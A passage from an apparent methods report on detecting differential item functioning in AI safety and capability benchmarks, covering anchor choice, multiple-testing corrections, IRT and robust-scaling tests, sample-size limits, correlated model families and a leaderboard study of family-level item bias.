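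|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| With item 5 as the anchor | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

The three unbiased items now look biased against the focal group, and the most biased item appears to have no DIF. If θ were safety, the focal group would look 0.8 units safer than it is. Both rows fit the responses equally well.

Purification is an attempt to find good anchors by trial and error. The analyst commonly begins by treating every item except the one under test as an anchor. When some items show DIF, the analyst drops them from the matching score, because models that did poorly on those items may have ended up in too low a stratum, and runs all the tests again until the list of items showing DIF stops changing. But as Wallin and Huang point out, a stable list isn't necessarily correct. The anchors from each round affect the tests that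 choose the next anchors, so a bad start can lead to a bad set that later rounds keep selecting.

A longer anchor set places the groups on a common scale more precisely if its items are free of DIF, but each added item increases the risk of including one that has DIF. *Anchor Selection Strategies for DIF Analysis* (Kopf, Zeileis and Strobl, 2015) reviews ways of picking anchors and proposes new ones. How well a strategy works depends on the number of items and respondents, how common and large the DIF is, and whether it mostly favors one group.

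An analyst can also choose anchors by thinking about how the items work. In a comparison of architectures, short, blunt requests might be good candidates if the judge scores the whole response, because differences in memory or in the order in which models generate text have less room to affect the score. The analyst would have to defend this guess about mechanisms, but it adds information that the response matrix lacks.

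### Many tests and the size of an effect

With a 5% threshold, a 400-item benchmark without any DIF would still produce about 20 flags. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.000125. The phishing item has a p-value of about 0.0004, so it would not be flagged at this stricter threshold despite its large effect.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false flags among all flags, instead of the chance of even one false flag. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/400, the next with 0.05 × 2/400, and so on. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that falls below its own threshold and flags every item up to that rank. The phishing item would be flagged if three other items had p-values at least as small, since the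 threshold for the fourth rank is 0.0005. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026) used this correction to compare 1,016 South African and 4,750 American students on a 30-item physics test.

A very large sample makes even trivial differences significant, so testers also sort items into three classes by the size of Δ:

| Class | Size of Δ | Odds ratio | If the reference group passes 50% of the time, the focal group passes |
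|---|---|---|---|
| A, negligible | Below 1 | Below 1.53 | More than about 39% |
| B, moderate | 1 to 1.5 | 1.53 to 1.89 | About 35% to 39% |
| C, large | 1.5 or more | 1.89 or more | About 35% or less |

The table shows DIF against the focal group, but the same classes apply in the other direction.

Other DIF tests have their own measures of size, which may put the same item in different size classes. Cichrová and colleagues examined data from 180,553 adolescents who had reported health complaints. Among those with the same average overall score, an estimated 83% of 15-year-olds and 70% of 11-year-olds would report trouble sleeping. Under the old cutoffs, the DIF in this item was negligible, moderate or large, depending on the measure. They derived new cutoffs from 1,008 simulated settings, each with 1,000 datasets. The new cutoffs worked better overall, but the sleep item's DIF still ranged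 from negligible to large.

In simulated samples of 200 or fewer, the methods wrongly found significant DIF in about 5% of the items without DIF. Most of these errors, affecting about 4% of the items without DIF, looked like large effects, because only a large difference can reach significance in a small sample. Requiring a large effect therefore screens out trivial findings in a large survey of adolescents but does little to prevent false positives in a comparison of a few dozen models. Across all sample sizes, even the best measures correctly classified only about 60% of items with uniform DIF.

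### What other tests add

The Mantel-Haenszel test is designed to detect uniform DIF, where the odds ratio is about the same at every level of the matching score. It can miss an item that favors one group at low scores and the other at high scores. Suppose the diffusion models' results on the phishing item stay the same, but the transformers split 20 / 20 in every stratum. The odds ratios are then 3, 1 and ⅓. The combined ratio is exactly 1 and Δ is 0, even though the item separates safer from less safe models only among the diffusion models.

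Logistic regression can pick this up. In the version that Swaminathan and Rogers proposed in 1990,

log odds of a safe response = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × group + β₃ × score × group

Let the score be −1, 0 or 1 for the three strata, and the group be 0 for transformers and 1 for diffusion models. For the original phishing item, β₂ is −1.10 and β₃ is 0, so the log odds for diffusion models are 1.10 lower at every score. This matches the Mantel-Haenszel result, since −1.10 is −ln 3. For the altered item, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is 1.10, which is non-uniform DIF. An analyst can also use the scores directly, without sorting the models into strata.

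Both methods match models on an observed score rather than on safety itself. Sočan's work implies that models with the same score can differ in expected safety if their groups have different averages, so an item without DIF can appear to have it. Matching on the total score avoids this problem if every item has the same discrimination and none has DIF, but real items rarely discriminate equally.

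SIBTEST, by Shealy and Stout, includes a correction for this. It uses differences in pass rates instead of odds. For the phishing item the differences are 25, 25 and 15 percentage points. With equal numbers in each stratum, the average is 21.7 points before any correction, well above the cutoff of 12.2 points that Cichrová and colleagues recommend for large DIF. SIBTEST can also test several items as a bundle, so an analyst who suspects that diffusion models have trouble with blanks in general could test all the fill-in-the-blank items together.

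A likelihood-ratio test based on item response theory matches groups on the estimated trait θ. The analyst fits the two-parameter model twice, first with the item's discrimination and difficulty equal in both groups, then with both free to differ. If freeing them raises twice the log-likelihood by more than 5.99, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The test detects both uniform and non-uniform DIF, but only if the model's curve has the right shape. Wallin and Huang describe a study of TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, in which some apparent DIF between countries came from fitting a symmetric curve to items whose true curve was asymmetric.

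Penalized methods choose the anchors and estimate DIF in one go. Let δ be the extra log odds that an item gives the focal group. The analyst looks for the parameter values that maximize

log-likelihood − λ Σ|δ|

The penalty pushes small values of δ to exactly zero, and the items with zero δ serve as anchors. A higher λ leaves fewer items flagged for DIF. The method still makes an assumption about the pattern of DIF, because the penalty favors solutions with few or small differences. It also makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable, since the same responses are used both to choose the anchors and to test the other items.

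*Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (Halpin, 2022) treats items with DIF as outliers. The analyst fits the IRT model to each group separately, and each item gives an estimate of the gap between the groups. Items without DIF should agree except for sampling error. The procedure starts from a central value such as the median, gives less weight to items further away, and ignores those beyond a cutoff. In Wallin and Huang's example, if the groups are equal, the five items give estimates of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.28, but the median is 0, which is correct.

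These methods also extend to more than two groups. Kaptur and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating Four Methods for Detecting Differential Item Functioning in Large-Scale Assessments*, compared four such methods, including generalized versions of the Mantel-Haenszel test and logistic regression. A researcher could use one to compare transformers, diffusion models, state-space models and hybrids at once.

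Regression-type DIF models can include several characteristics at once, such as architecture, size and whether reasoning is on. They can detect an item that works differently only for a combination of characteristics, such as diffusion models with reasoning on. But they can't separate the effects of characteristics that always occur together, such as a diffusion architecture and one developer's safety training.

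*Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, treats prompt settings, such as the order and format of answer options, as the groups. It analyzes five language models across 6,005 combinations of settings and finds that scores depend strongly on the settings, more so for some models than others. A few tasks also became unusually hard or easy under particular settings, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks. An analyst who tested transformers with one prompt format and diffusion models with another could mistake an effect of the format for DIF between architectures.

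Most of these tests treat respondents as independent, but six Qwen models have more in common than six models from different developers, much as pupils at one school resemble each other. Svetina Valdivia, Huang and Botter (2024), in *Detecting differential item functioning in presence of multilevel data*, simulated respondents in clusters and compared two ordinary tests with versions that account for clustering. No method was best in every condition. The ordinary version of an IRT-based test was among the best at avoiding false alarms, so a more complicated method isn't necessarily worth the extra effort. With small samples and small DIF, all four methods missed most of the affected items.

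### When most items are biased

Purification works well when DIF is rare or when it favors each group about equally often. Halpin notes that it produces too many false alarms once about a quarter of the items are biased in the same direction. The matching score then understates one group's safety, so that group's models are placed in strata with less safe models from the other group. As a result, unbiased items appear to favor the group whose safety is understated.

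Robust scaling tolerates more items with DIF. Halpin simulated a 16-item test with 500 people per group and made some items harder for one group, all by the same amount. False alarms stayed at an acceptable level until 7 of the 16 items had DIF. In the same paper, he argues that one half is the limit for any method without outside information. If 8 of the 16 items are harder for one group by the same amount, an equally good explanation is that the other 8 are easier for it. Beyond one half, a method that relies on the majority will treat the biased items as the unbiased ones. If three of five items favored diffusion models by 0.6 and the other two were neutral, the median would be 0.6. The neutral items would appear biased against diffusion models, and diffusion models would appear 0.6 units safer than they are.

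About half of a benchmark's items can show DIF. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compared MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, in English and ten other languages. On average, 48.3% of the items had significant DIF relative to English, and the figure reached 63% for Swahili and Telugu. These groups are languages, so the results are only weak evidence of how common DIF is between architectures. But the problems are supposed to be the same in every language, and an analyst who assumed that most of them worked the same way would have been wrong for some languages.

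As a precaution, analysts can repeat the analysis with different anchors and report any conclusion that changes. They can also check how much DIF affects the whole comparison. Halpin (2024), in *Differential test functioning via robust scaling*, proposes estimating the gap between groups twice, once with all items and once giving less weight to those with DIF. His software package, *robustDIF* (Halpin, 2026), can test both single items and the test as a whole. If the two estimates are close, the DIF that the method can detect has little effect on the comparison, though neither estimate can reveal a bias shared by every item.

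### When the matching score mixes safety with capability

A matching score can also fail because it combines two different abilities. Suppose half of a 100-item benchmark consists of plain harmful requests, and the other half hides the harm inside long, confusing documents. The second kind requires reading skill as well as caution. A typical transformer and a typical diffusion model both score 60, but in different ways:

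| | Plain requests (50 items) | Long documents (50 items) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 40% safe | 80% safe | 60 |
| Diffusion models | 60% safe | 60% safe | 60 |

An analyst who matches the models on total score finds Δ = +1.9 for the plain requests and −2.3 for the long documents, so every item on the benchmark appears to have large DIF. But in this example, diffusion models are more cautious and worse at reading than transformers with the same total score. If the analyst matched the models on both caution and reading skill, there might be no DIF on any item.

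Purification won't help, because there is no sound set of items to find. It might keep the plain requests as anchors and flag the long documents as biased against diffusion models, or do the reverse. A better approach is to match on two scores or fit an IRT model with two traits. Researchers could also match on safety items plus a separate capability test, as long as that test is comparable across architectures.

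Whether reading skill is a nuisance depends on what the benchmark should measure, as with the cleaning-products item. If reading skill belongs in the results, it should probably have a separate score.

### Software for AI response data

torch_measure, a Python package for AI evaluation, now includes a Mantel-Haenszel DIF test that takes a response matrix and a group label for each model. AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.validity* (2026) shows that the function divides the models into five bins by total score, calculates Δ for every item and flags items where Δ is above 1 or below −1.

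This makes a first look easy, but several details could mislead someone who uses the output as a finished analysis:

- The function flags items by effect size alone. It doesn't return a significance test or correct for the number of items, so with few models it can flag many items by chance.
- There is no purification. Every item, including the one under test, counts toward the matching score.
- Missing responses add nothing to the total, so a model that skipped items gets matched with less safe ones.
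- The odds ratio is upside down compared with the ETS convention. The phishing item would come out as +2.58, which an ETS analyst would read as favoring diffusion models.
- If every diffusion model passes an item and every transformer fails it, the formula would divide by zero. The function then sets the odds ratio to 1, so the most extreme DIF in favor of the focal group gets no flag.

An analyst can deal with most of these by rerunning the function on selected items and calculating the significance tests separately.

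### What to do with a flagged item

A DIF flag is a reason to read the item. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* checked 107 items from a new emotional intelligence test for DIF by sex and by racial or ethnic group. A fairness committee reviewed the content and statistics of the 12 flagged items and recommended removing 6. For a safety item, reviewers can also read the responses. If diffusion models often fail the phishing item, reviewers can see whether the models wrote a working phishing email or filled the blanks with something harmless.

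The first of four main options is to keep the item as it is. This makes sense if the effect is small or if the difference is part of what the test should measure. If attackers can send a model templates with blanks, a diffusion model that completes them is less safe in a way that matters, and the item should count. One item like this on a 400-item benchmark adds only about 0.05 percentage points to the score gap between equally safe groups, while 40 of them would add about 2 points. Items that favor opposite groups can cancel out in the average, though a buyer who cares about phishing would still want to know about this item.

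Dropping the item removes a suspected source of bias, but it also narrows what the benchmark covers and can change the conclusion. *An Investigation of Differential Item Functioning* compared 676 nurses and 138 physicians on a questionnaire about infection control. Their knowledge scores were almost identical (p = 0.89), but differed significantly (p < 0.001) after the researchers dropped one flagged item. Nurses scored significantly higher on attitudes, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers dropped two items. The new results aren't necessarily correct, because the anchors used to flag the items could be wrong, and the dropped items might have measured something important.

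Rescoring is the best choice when the problem is how the judge marks the response. Some diffusion models might write "I can't help with this" in the blanks of a template, and a judge that sees a completed template might mark the response unsafe. Changing the scoring rule would remove the error and keep the prompt. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) develops a more general version for computer-based tests. A record of each person's actions can help estimate the unwanted skill, and a new scoring rule can then reduce its effect. A diffusion model's intermediate passes or a reasoning model's written reasoning might serve a similar purpose, but these records are so different that using them could introduce a new difference between architectures.

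The last option is to keep the item but give it separate parameters for each group. The phishing item would have a higher difficulty for diffusion models, so those that pass it would get credit for passing a harder item. The item would still help rank models within each architecture, but the gap between the architectures would depend only on the remaining shared items. The resulting scores are harder to explain than a percentage, and the comparison between architectures would leave out a weakness in diffusion models that may be real.

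Liu and Rogers (2021), in *Treatments of Differential Item Functioning*, compared deleting items, ignoring the DIF, using separate parameters, and modeling the DIF as a second trait. According to *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the PROMIS-Cancer-Anxiety item bank*, they advise that the choice should depend on the purpose of the test and that ignoring the DIF is preferable when it is small. *Psychometric properties and reference values of nine PROMIS parent-proxy measures for children*, a study of health questionnaires in the Netherlands, offers a practical way to decide whether it is small enough. The study calculated each child's score with and without the flagged items, then reported the average change, the largest change and the share of children whose score moved by at least a tenth of a standard deviation. A benchmark's developers could publish the same figures for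 models, along with any changes in rank.

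## Simulation studies of how many models are needed

The phishing example compared 120 transformers with 120 diffusion models. Real safety data are much less balanced. The 192 chat models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested include 36 Qwen models but none whose name identifies it as a diffusion model.

Psychometricians use simulation to find out how well a method works on samples like this, because they know the right answer only in a simulation. If two analyses of real responses disagree about the discrimination of a HarmBench item, at least one is wrong, but no one can tell which from the responses.

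In a simulation, the researcher chooses a θ for every model and an a and b for every item, calculates the probability of each safe response, and draws a 1 or 0 at random with that probability. The researcher then runs the estimation software on the resulting matrix and compares its estimates with the true values. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes a version in which the researcher fits a statistical model to real data, treats the estimates as the truth, generates new matrices from them, and fits the model again. Before comparing the two sets of estimates, the researcher gives them the same mean and standard deviation, so this check can't detect an error that shifts every estimate equally.

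The design of a simulation largely determines how encouraging its results are. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated eight security products facing six kinds of attack, with a third of the combinations untested and one weak product facing only easy attacks. A ranking by average score had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking, while IRT recovered it perfectly. Such gaps occur in practice. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, LiveCodeBench's matrix of 72 models and 1,055 programming problems is 88.8% full, because older models answered only the earlier problems.

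Kang's simulation shows that IRT can handle missing data under good conditions. Kang drew 500 responses for each product and attack, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per model and item. Kang also generated the data from the same equation that the analysis then fitted, with no DIF. The simulation therefore does not show that eight systems are enough to find a biased item.

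### Many items and few models

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated conditions closer to those of real benchmarks, which have few models and a great many items. The models' abilities may also be skewed or fall into clumps, while standard software often assumes a bell curve. Jiang and colleagues took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks, generated responses under three common IRT models, and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions:

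- Marginal maximum likelihood looks for the item parameters that make the responses most probable, averaging over an assumed distribution of θ.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible sets of parameter values instead of finding a single best set.
- Variational inference approximates the range of plausible values with a simpler distribution, which is usually faster.
- A pseudo-Siamese neural network estimates model and item parameters in two separate branches. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used one to analyze 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks.

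The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scale up could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. A safety team with 5,000 prompts and 60 models might therefore find that the classical methods can't finish and the scalable ones give bad estimates. Reliability depends on the distribution of the models' abilities as well as the number of models.

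Adding prompts doesn't make up for having too few models. In simulations reported in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), adding items while keeping the number of models fixed improved the estimates of θ but barely improved those of the item parameters a and b. Each new item provides another observation of every model, but almost no information about the other items. A benchmark with 5,000 prompts and 20 models might therefore rank the models well but provide too little evidence about each prompt for a DIF test.

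The two-parameter equation gives a limit on how good that evidence can be. One response provides at most a²/4 units of information about an item's difficulty, and the standard error is at least 1 divided by the square root of the total information. With a = 1.5, eight diffusion models provide at most 4.5 units, so the standard error is at least 0.47. The difficulty of the cleaning-products item differed by 1 between architectures, which is at most about two standard errors. The standard error is this small only if the analyst knows every θ exactly and all eight models have a θ equal to the item's difficulty.

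### What priors can and cannot repair

With few models, some item estimates diverge. If every model above a certain θ happens to pass an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits slightly better, so the estimate of a grows without limit. The estimate of b can also diverge if nearly every model passes an item.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked how much this mattered on real safety benchmarks. They randomly split their models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each half. They then picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second. They averaged the results over 10 such splits.

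| Discrimination retained in the other half | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Without priors | 28% | 38% |
| With priors | 68% | 76% |

At 28%, a set of items with an average discrimination of 5 in one half would average only 1.4 in the other. A short safety test built from those items would discriminate much less well than expected.

A prior is an assumption about which parameter values are plausible before the analyst sees the data. It pulls extreme estimates toward ordinary values, most strongly where there is little data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put priors on each item's discrimination and intercept (which equals −ab), and report that most estimates hardly changed.

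The improvement is real, but this check measures the stability of the item estimates, not their accuracy. A prior strong enough to give every item the same discrimination would score 100% without identifying the best items. The random split could also put related models, such as the Qwen models, in both halves. Keeping each family in one half would make the test harder and closer to applying old item estimates to a new architecture.

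Priors can also make DIF appear where there is none. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 2 for both architectures, and the analyst fits each group separately with a prior centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With a large group of transformers and a standard error of 0.15, the prior pulls a raw estimate of 2 down to about 1.96. With a few diffusion models and a standard error of 0.5, it pulls the same raw estimate down to 1.6, so the item looks 0.36 easier for diffusion models. A prior on the difference between the groups avoids this, but it also pulls estimates of real DIF toward zero.

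### A rare architecture in a DIF test

Dividing the number of models in the phishing example by ten leaves the odds ratio at 3 but makes it far less certain. (One group would contain fractions of a model, but the calculation is only approximate anyway.)

| Transformers | Diffusion models | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 3 | 1.7 to 5.4 |
| 120 | 12 | 3 | 0.8 to 11 |
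| 12 | 12 | 3 | 0.5 to 19 |

The middle row shows the most likely situation for a new architecture. Its interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no DIF, but also with DIF much larger than the usual cutoff for a large effect. Testing more transformers would barely narrow the interval, which would still run from about 0.8 to 11 with an unlimited number of them, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 12 diffusion models.

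The same formula gives a rough idea of how many diffusion models an analyst needs for an 80% chance of detecting DIF, if transformers are unlimited and the matching is perfect:

| True odds ratio | Testing one item at the 5% level | Testing 400 items with the Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 33 | About 91 |
| 1.89, the cutoff for large DIF | About 97 | About 270 |

An analyst who names one suspicious item in advance needs roughly a third as many diffusion models as one who searches the whole benchmark.

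Simulations of human tests, where the matching is imperfect, are no more reassuring. Mazor, Clauser and Hambleton (1992) concluded that a sample of 200 is acceptable only for detecting severe DIF, according to *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*. The Mantel-Haenszel test missed more than half of their DIF items with 500 or fewer people per group, and 25% to 30% even with 2,000 per group. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) also found that the ETS rule for large DIF often had low detection rates in large samples.

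Awuor (2008), in *Effect of Unequal Sample Sizes on the Power of DIF Detection*, simulated the Mantel-Haenszel test and SIBTEST and found low power and too many false positives when one group was a tenth the size of the other.

Finer scoring may reduce the number of models needed. *The Effect of Small Sample Size on Measurement Equivalence of Psychometric Questionnaires* simulated questionnaire items with several ordered answers. For items with five or seven categories, 200 people in the reference group and 100 in the focal group were enough to detect uniform DIF, provided the trait had a suitable distribution. Three-category items required 400 and 100. A benchmark whose judge grades responses on a five-point scale loses some information when it converts the grades to 1 or 0. Even with finer scoring, a focal group of 100 diffusion models would be large.

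### Why relatives count for less

These figures are for independent models, but many models are closely related. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models in the Qwen-2.5-7B family alone. Some are fine-tunes, made by training an existing model further, and others are merges, which combine the parameters of several models. Models with the same architecture aren't necessarily related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture and found six separate lineages, each descended from a model trained from scratch.

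Related models tend to fail the same items. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found a median correlation of 0.71 between the scores of sibling models on a capability leaderboard, compared with 0.50 between models from different providers. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, estimated that 17 visual question-answering models from eight families had the statistical power of 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models.

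Some of this correlation is harmless in a DIF test. Unrelated models correlate because they find the same items hard, and the test already allows for an item's difficulty. Taking that part out leaves a correlation between siblings of roughly (0.71 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.4. The usual formula for the effective number of independent models is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of siblings and ρ is their correlation. With ρ = 0.4, 12 siblings count as 2.2 models and 40 siblings count as 2.4. However many fine-tunes someone adds, one base model never counts as more than 1/ρ, or 2.5. If the 120 diffusion models in the phishing example were fine-tunes of three base models, with 40 from each, they would count as about seven. Reaching the 33 models in the table would take at least 14 base models.

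The value of 0.4 is only a rough guide, because it comes from capability tests and some siblings are more alike than others. Among the variants Yang and Chen trained themselves, median correlations were 0.81 for those made by preference training, which changed the model very little, and between 0.42 and 0.58 for those made by ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning aimed at refusals could make siblings differ more on safety items than on mathematics.

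Relatedness can also produce a false finding. Suppose all the diffusion models descend from one base model whose training data included many phishing templates. They might all fail the phishing item for that reason, and if the analyst treated them as independent, the test would give strong evidence of DIF between architectures. Adding more fine-tunes of that base would only make the p-value smaller. To separate a quirk of one base model from an effect of denoising, the analyst needs diffusion models that different teams trained from scratch on different data.

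### Why repeated samples don't add models

Asking each model the same question 100 times is an easy way to get more data, but it reduces uncertainty only up to a point. Suppose 12 diffusion models have an average chance of 50% of responding safely to an item, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between models. With one response from each model, the standard error of the group's pass rate is 14 points. With 100 responses each, it falls to 8.7 points. More responses would barely reduce it, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which 12 models are in the group. An analyst who treated the 1,200 responses as coming from 1,200 models would report a standard error of 1.4 points.

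*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls this mistake pseudoreplication. The same care is needed when samples share a prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2, which produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic drew five responses per prompt, so dividing the 4 prompts by all 1,640 responses would incorrectly give 0.24%.

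Statistical methods can account for the grouping of responses by model, but only if there are enough models. According to *GYROval* (2026), a common minimum is about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20 models, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends that studies with very few independent models describe the models tested without generalizing to others. For example, a team that tested three diffusion models could report that all three failed the phishing item, but not that diffusion models in general fail it.

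Before running a DIF analysis, a team can simulate data with the same number of items, the same number of models from each architecture and the same family relationships as its own. It can make some items harder for one architecture, then count how many of them the test detects and how many other items it wrongly flags. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from Jiang and colleagues' work that researchers should check whether their software runs and recovers item parameters with the numbers of models and items they have. Simulated models from the same family need to share errors as real ones do, or the results will be too optimistic. If the test detects only one in ten of the altered items, finding no DIF on the real benchmark is very weak evidence that its items work the same way for both architectures.

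## Response data from capability leaderboards: do items favor model families?

Public capability leaderboards have results from thousands of models, which a DIF test needs and safety benchmarks lack. Researchers usually group these models by family because a model's name tends to indicate its family. Most families share the left-to-right transformer design, so comparing them shows how differently items work across groups of models with roughly the same architecture. A claim that an item works differently for diffusion models needs a difference larger than the differences between these families.

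### Keeping only the items that work alike for every family

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) tests whether closely ranked models keep their order when a benchmark is reduced to its least family-dependent items. It uses published responses to five benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), its harder successor MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard or BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Each benchmark had 1,267 to 14,042 items and responses from 1,823 to 5,000 models.

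The five families were Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral (including Mixtral) and Phi. Zheng and Yang assigned models to them by looking for those names in the model's identifier, and left out any model that matched none of them or more than one. The analysis then went as follows:

1. Divide the owners, meaning the accounts that uploaded the models, into two halves. Keep at most five models per owner from each family.
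2. In one half, estimate the models' abilities from their responses, without using the family labels.
3. For each item, estimate how much better or worse each family does than those abilities predict.
4. Keep the half of the items on which the families differ least.
5. Score the models in the other half on these low-DIF items, and count how many close pairs change order.
6. Swap the two halves and repeat, so that every model's score comes from items chosen without its owner's responses.
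7. Repeat the count with 1,000 random sets of items of the same size.

The model behind the second and third steps is

log odds of a correct answer = η + b + δ

where η is what a model's abilities predict for the item, b is how easy the item is, and δ is the extra advantage of the model's family. The five δ values for an item sum to zero, so an advantage is always relative to the other families. Zheng and Yang measured an item's DIF by the distance between its highest and lowest δ. A bias that helped one family equally on every item would end up in η, as in any analysis that relies on responses alone.

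The model measures ability on multiple dimensions. With only one, a family that is good at history would show DIF on every history question. Zheng and Yang chose the number of dimensions by checking predictions for models and items that they had left out of the fit, which gave 8 for WinoGrande and 128 for BBH and MMLU. The adjustment may still miss some real differences in ability, which would then look like DIF. It may also be so flexible that some of the 128 dimensions track family membership itself and absorb DIF.

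The low-DIF items also had to match the full benchmark in subject mix and difficulty. Zheng and Yang sorted the items of each subject or task into up to four difficulty levels, picked half the items at each level, and weighted them so that every level counted as much as in the full benchmark. The random sets had the same composition. If low-DIF items change more rankings than random items do, the cause can't be a shorter or easier test or a different mix of subjects.

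### Close pairs change order, but the overall ranking hardly does

The full benchmark and the low-DIF items gave similar overall rankings, with correlations (Kendall's tau) between 0.900 and 0.948. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order. Pairs that started within one percentage point of each other were much less stable:

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Changed order on low-DIF items | Changed order on random items | Excess (points) | Excess with a second method (points) |
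|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| BBH | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | 2.7 |

When two models from different families scored within one point of each other on MMLU-Pro, the leader also led on the low-DIF items only slightly more than half the time. WinoGrande showed no excess reversals, but it is the shortest of the five tests. One point on it is about 13 items, and a third of the close pairs changed order even on random halves of the test.

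The last column shows a check on the ability adjustment. In the main analysis, Zheng and Yang approximated the abilities with a fast matrix decomposition. For the check, they fitted a multi-ability IRT model directly to the responses. The excess remained significant on the same four benchmarks but fell by more than half on BBH and MMLU, so the evidence that the effect exists looks stronger than the evidence for its size.

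Part of the excess is unrelated to family differences. Zheng and Yang found that close pairs within the same family also changed order about 10 points more often on low-DIF items than on random ones, so low-DIF items must differ from the rest in some way that also reorders models within a family. The additional effect for pairs from different families ranged from 6.7 points on BBH to 18.0 points on MMLU-Pro. Zheng and Yang added this comparison after the main analysis and did not repeat it with the second method. On BBH, the second method's entire excess of 7.5 points is smaller than the 10.2 points that the first method found within families, so it is unclear how much of it, if any, is related to family differences.

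The low-DIF items may measure a different mix of abilities. To rule this out, an analyst would replace each low-DIF item with another that calls on the same abilities and see whether the rankings still changed. Zheng and Yang found very few such substitutes. With a tolerance of half a unit of log odds, MMLU had one usable pair of items and MMLU-Pro had 28. Hardly any two items are alike across dozens of ability dimensions, so we can't tell from the responses whether the rankings changed because the new test has less DIF or because it measures something slightly different.

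Some simpler explanations for the excess fail. It stayed between 14.2 and 24.0 points on the four benchmarks when the random items also matched the low-DIF items in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. It also remained after each of nine changes to the set of models, such as dropping each family in turn, keeping one model per owner and family, and excluding models whose names identified them as merges or distillations.

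### Do the same items favor the same families again?

Zheng and Yang estimated the family effects separately in each half of the owners and found that they recurred, which suggests they are not just noise. The typical correlation between the halves ranged from 0.308 on HellaSwag to 0.589 on BBH. Between 31.5% and 38.5% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with 20% expected by chance. Among items in the top fifth in both halves, 44.3% to 72.5% favored the same family most in each half. All these figures were higher than in any of 500 random reshufflings of the items.

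This is good evidence that the effects are stable across uploaders, but weaker evidence that they are stable across independently trained models, because both halves can contain models that different uploaders fine-tuned from the same Llama base model.

WinoGrande's item effects also replicated, with a correlation of 0.465, even though its close pairs showed no excess. Items that favor different families can cancel out in the total score, so a benchmark can contain a lot of reproducible DIF that has little effect on its rankings.

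Removing high-DIF items did not consistently raise any family's scores. The Gemma models scored 2.04 points higher on the low-DIF half of MMLU than on the full test, but 0.51 points lower on the low-DIF half of HellaSwag. Llama models lost 1.48 points on HellaSwag and gained 0.14 on WinoGrande. These results don't support the idea that benchmarks in general are unfair to one family. Shifts of a point or two can reorder near ties but could not explain the 8-point gap between the invented transformer and diffusion model. Safety items may behave differently from these capability items.

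To see whether content explains the DIF, Zheng and Yang paired 250 items that had high DIF in both halves with 250 similar items that did not. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labeled every question for ten features, such as quantitative reasoning, negation and wordplay, without being told which group it was in. A feature counted as an explanation only if both labelers found a significant difference of at least 8 percentage points in the same direction, and that direction held on at least three benchmarks. No feature qualified. The largest difference was in spatial and temporal content, which one labeler found 9.6 points less often in the high-DIF items, while the other put the difference at 0.8 points. Broad subject matter doesn't seem to explain the DIF, though a human expert might notice a subtler pattern.

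### Causes that don't show in the question

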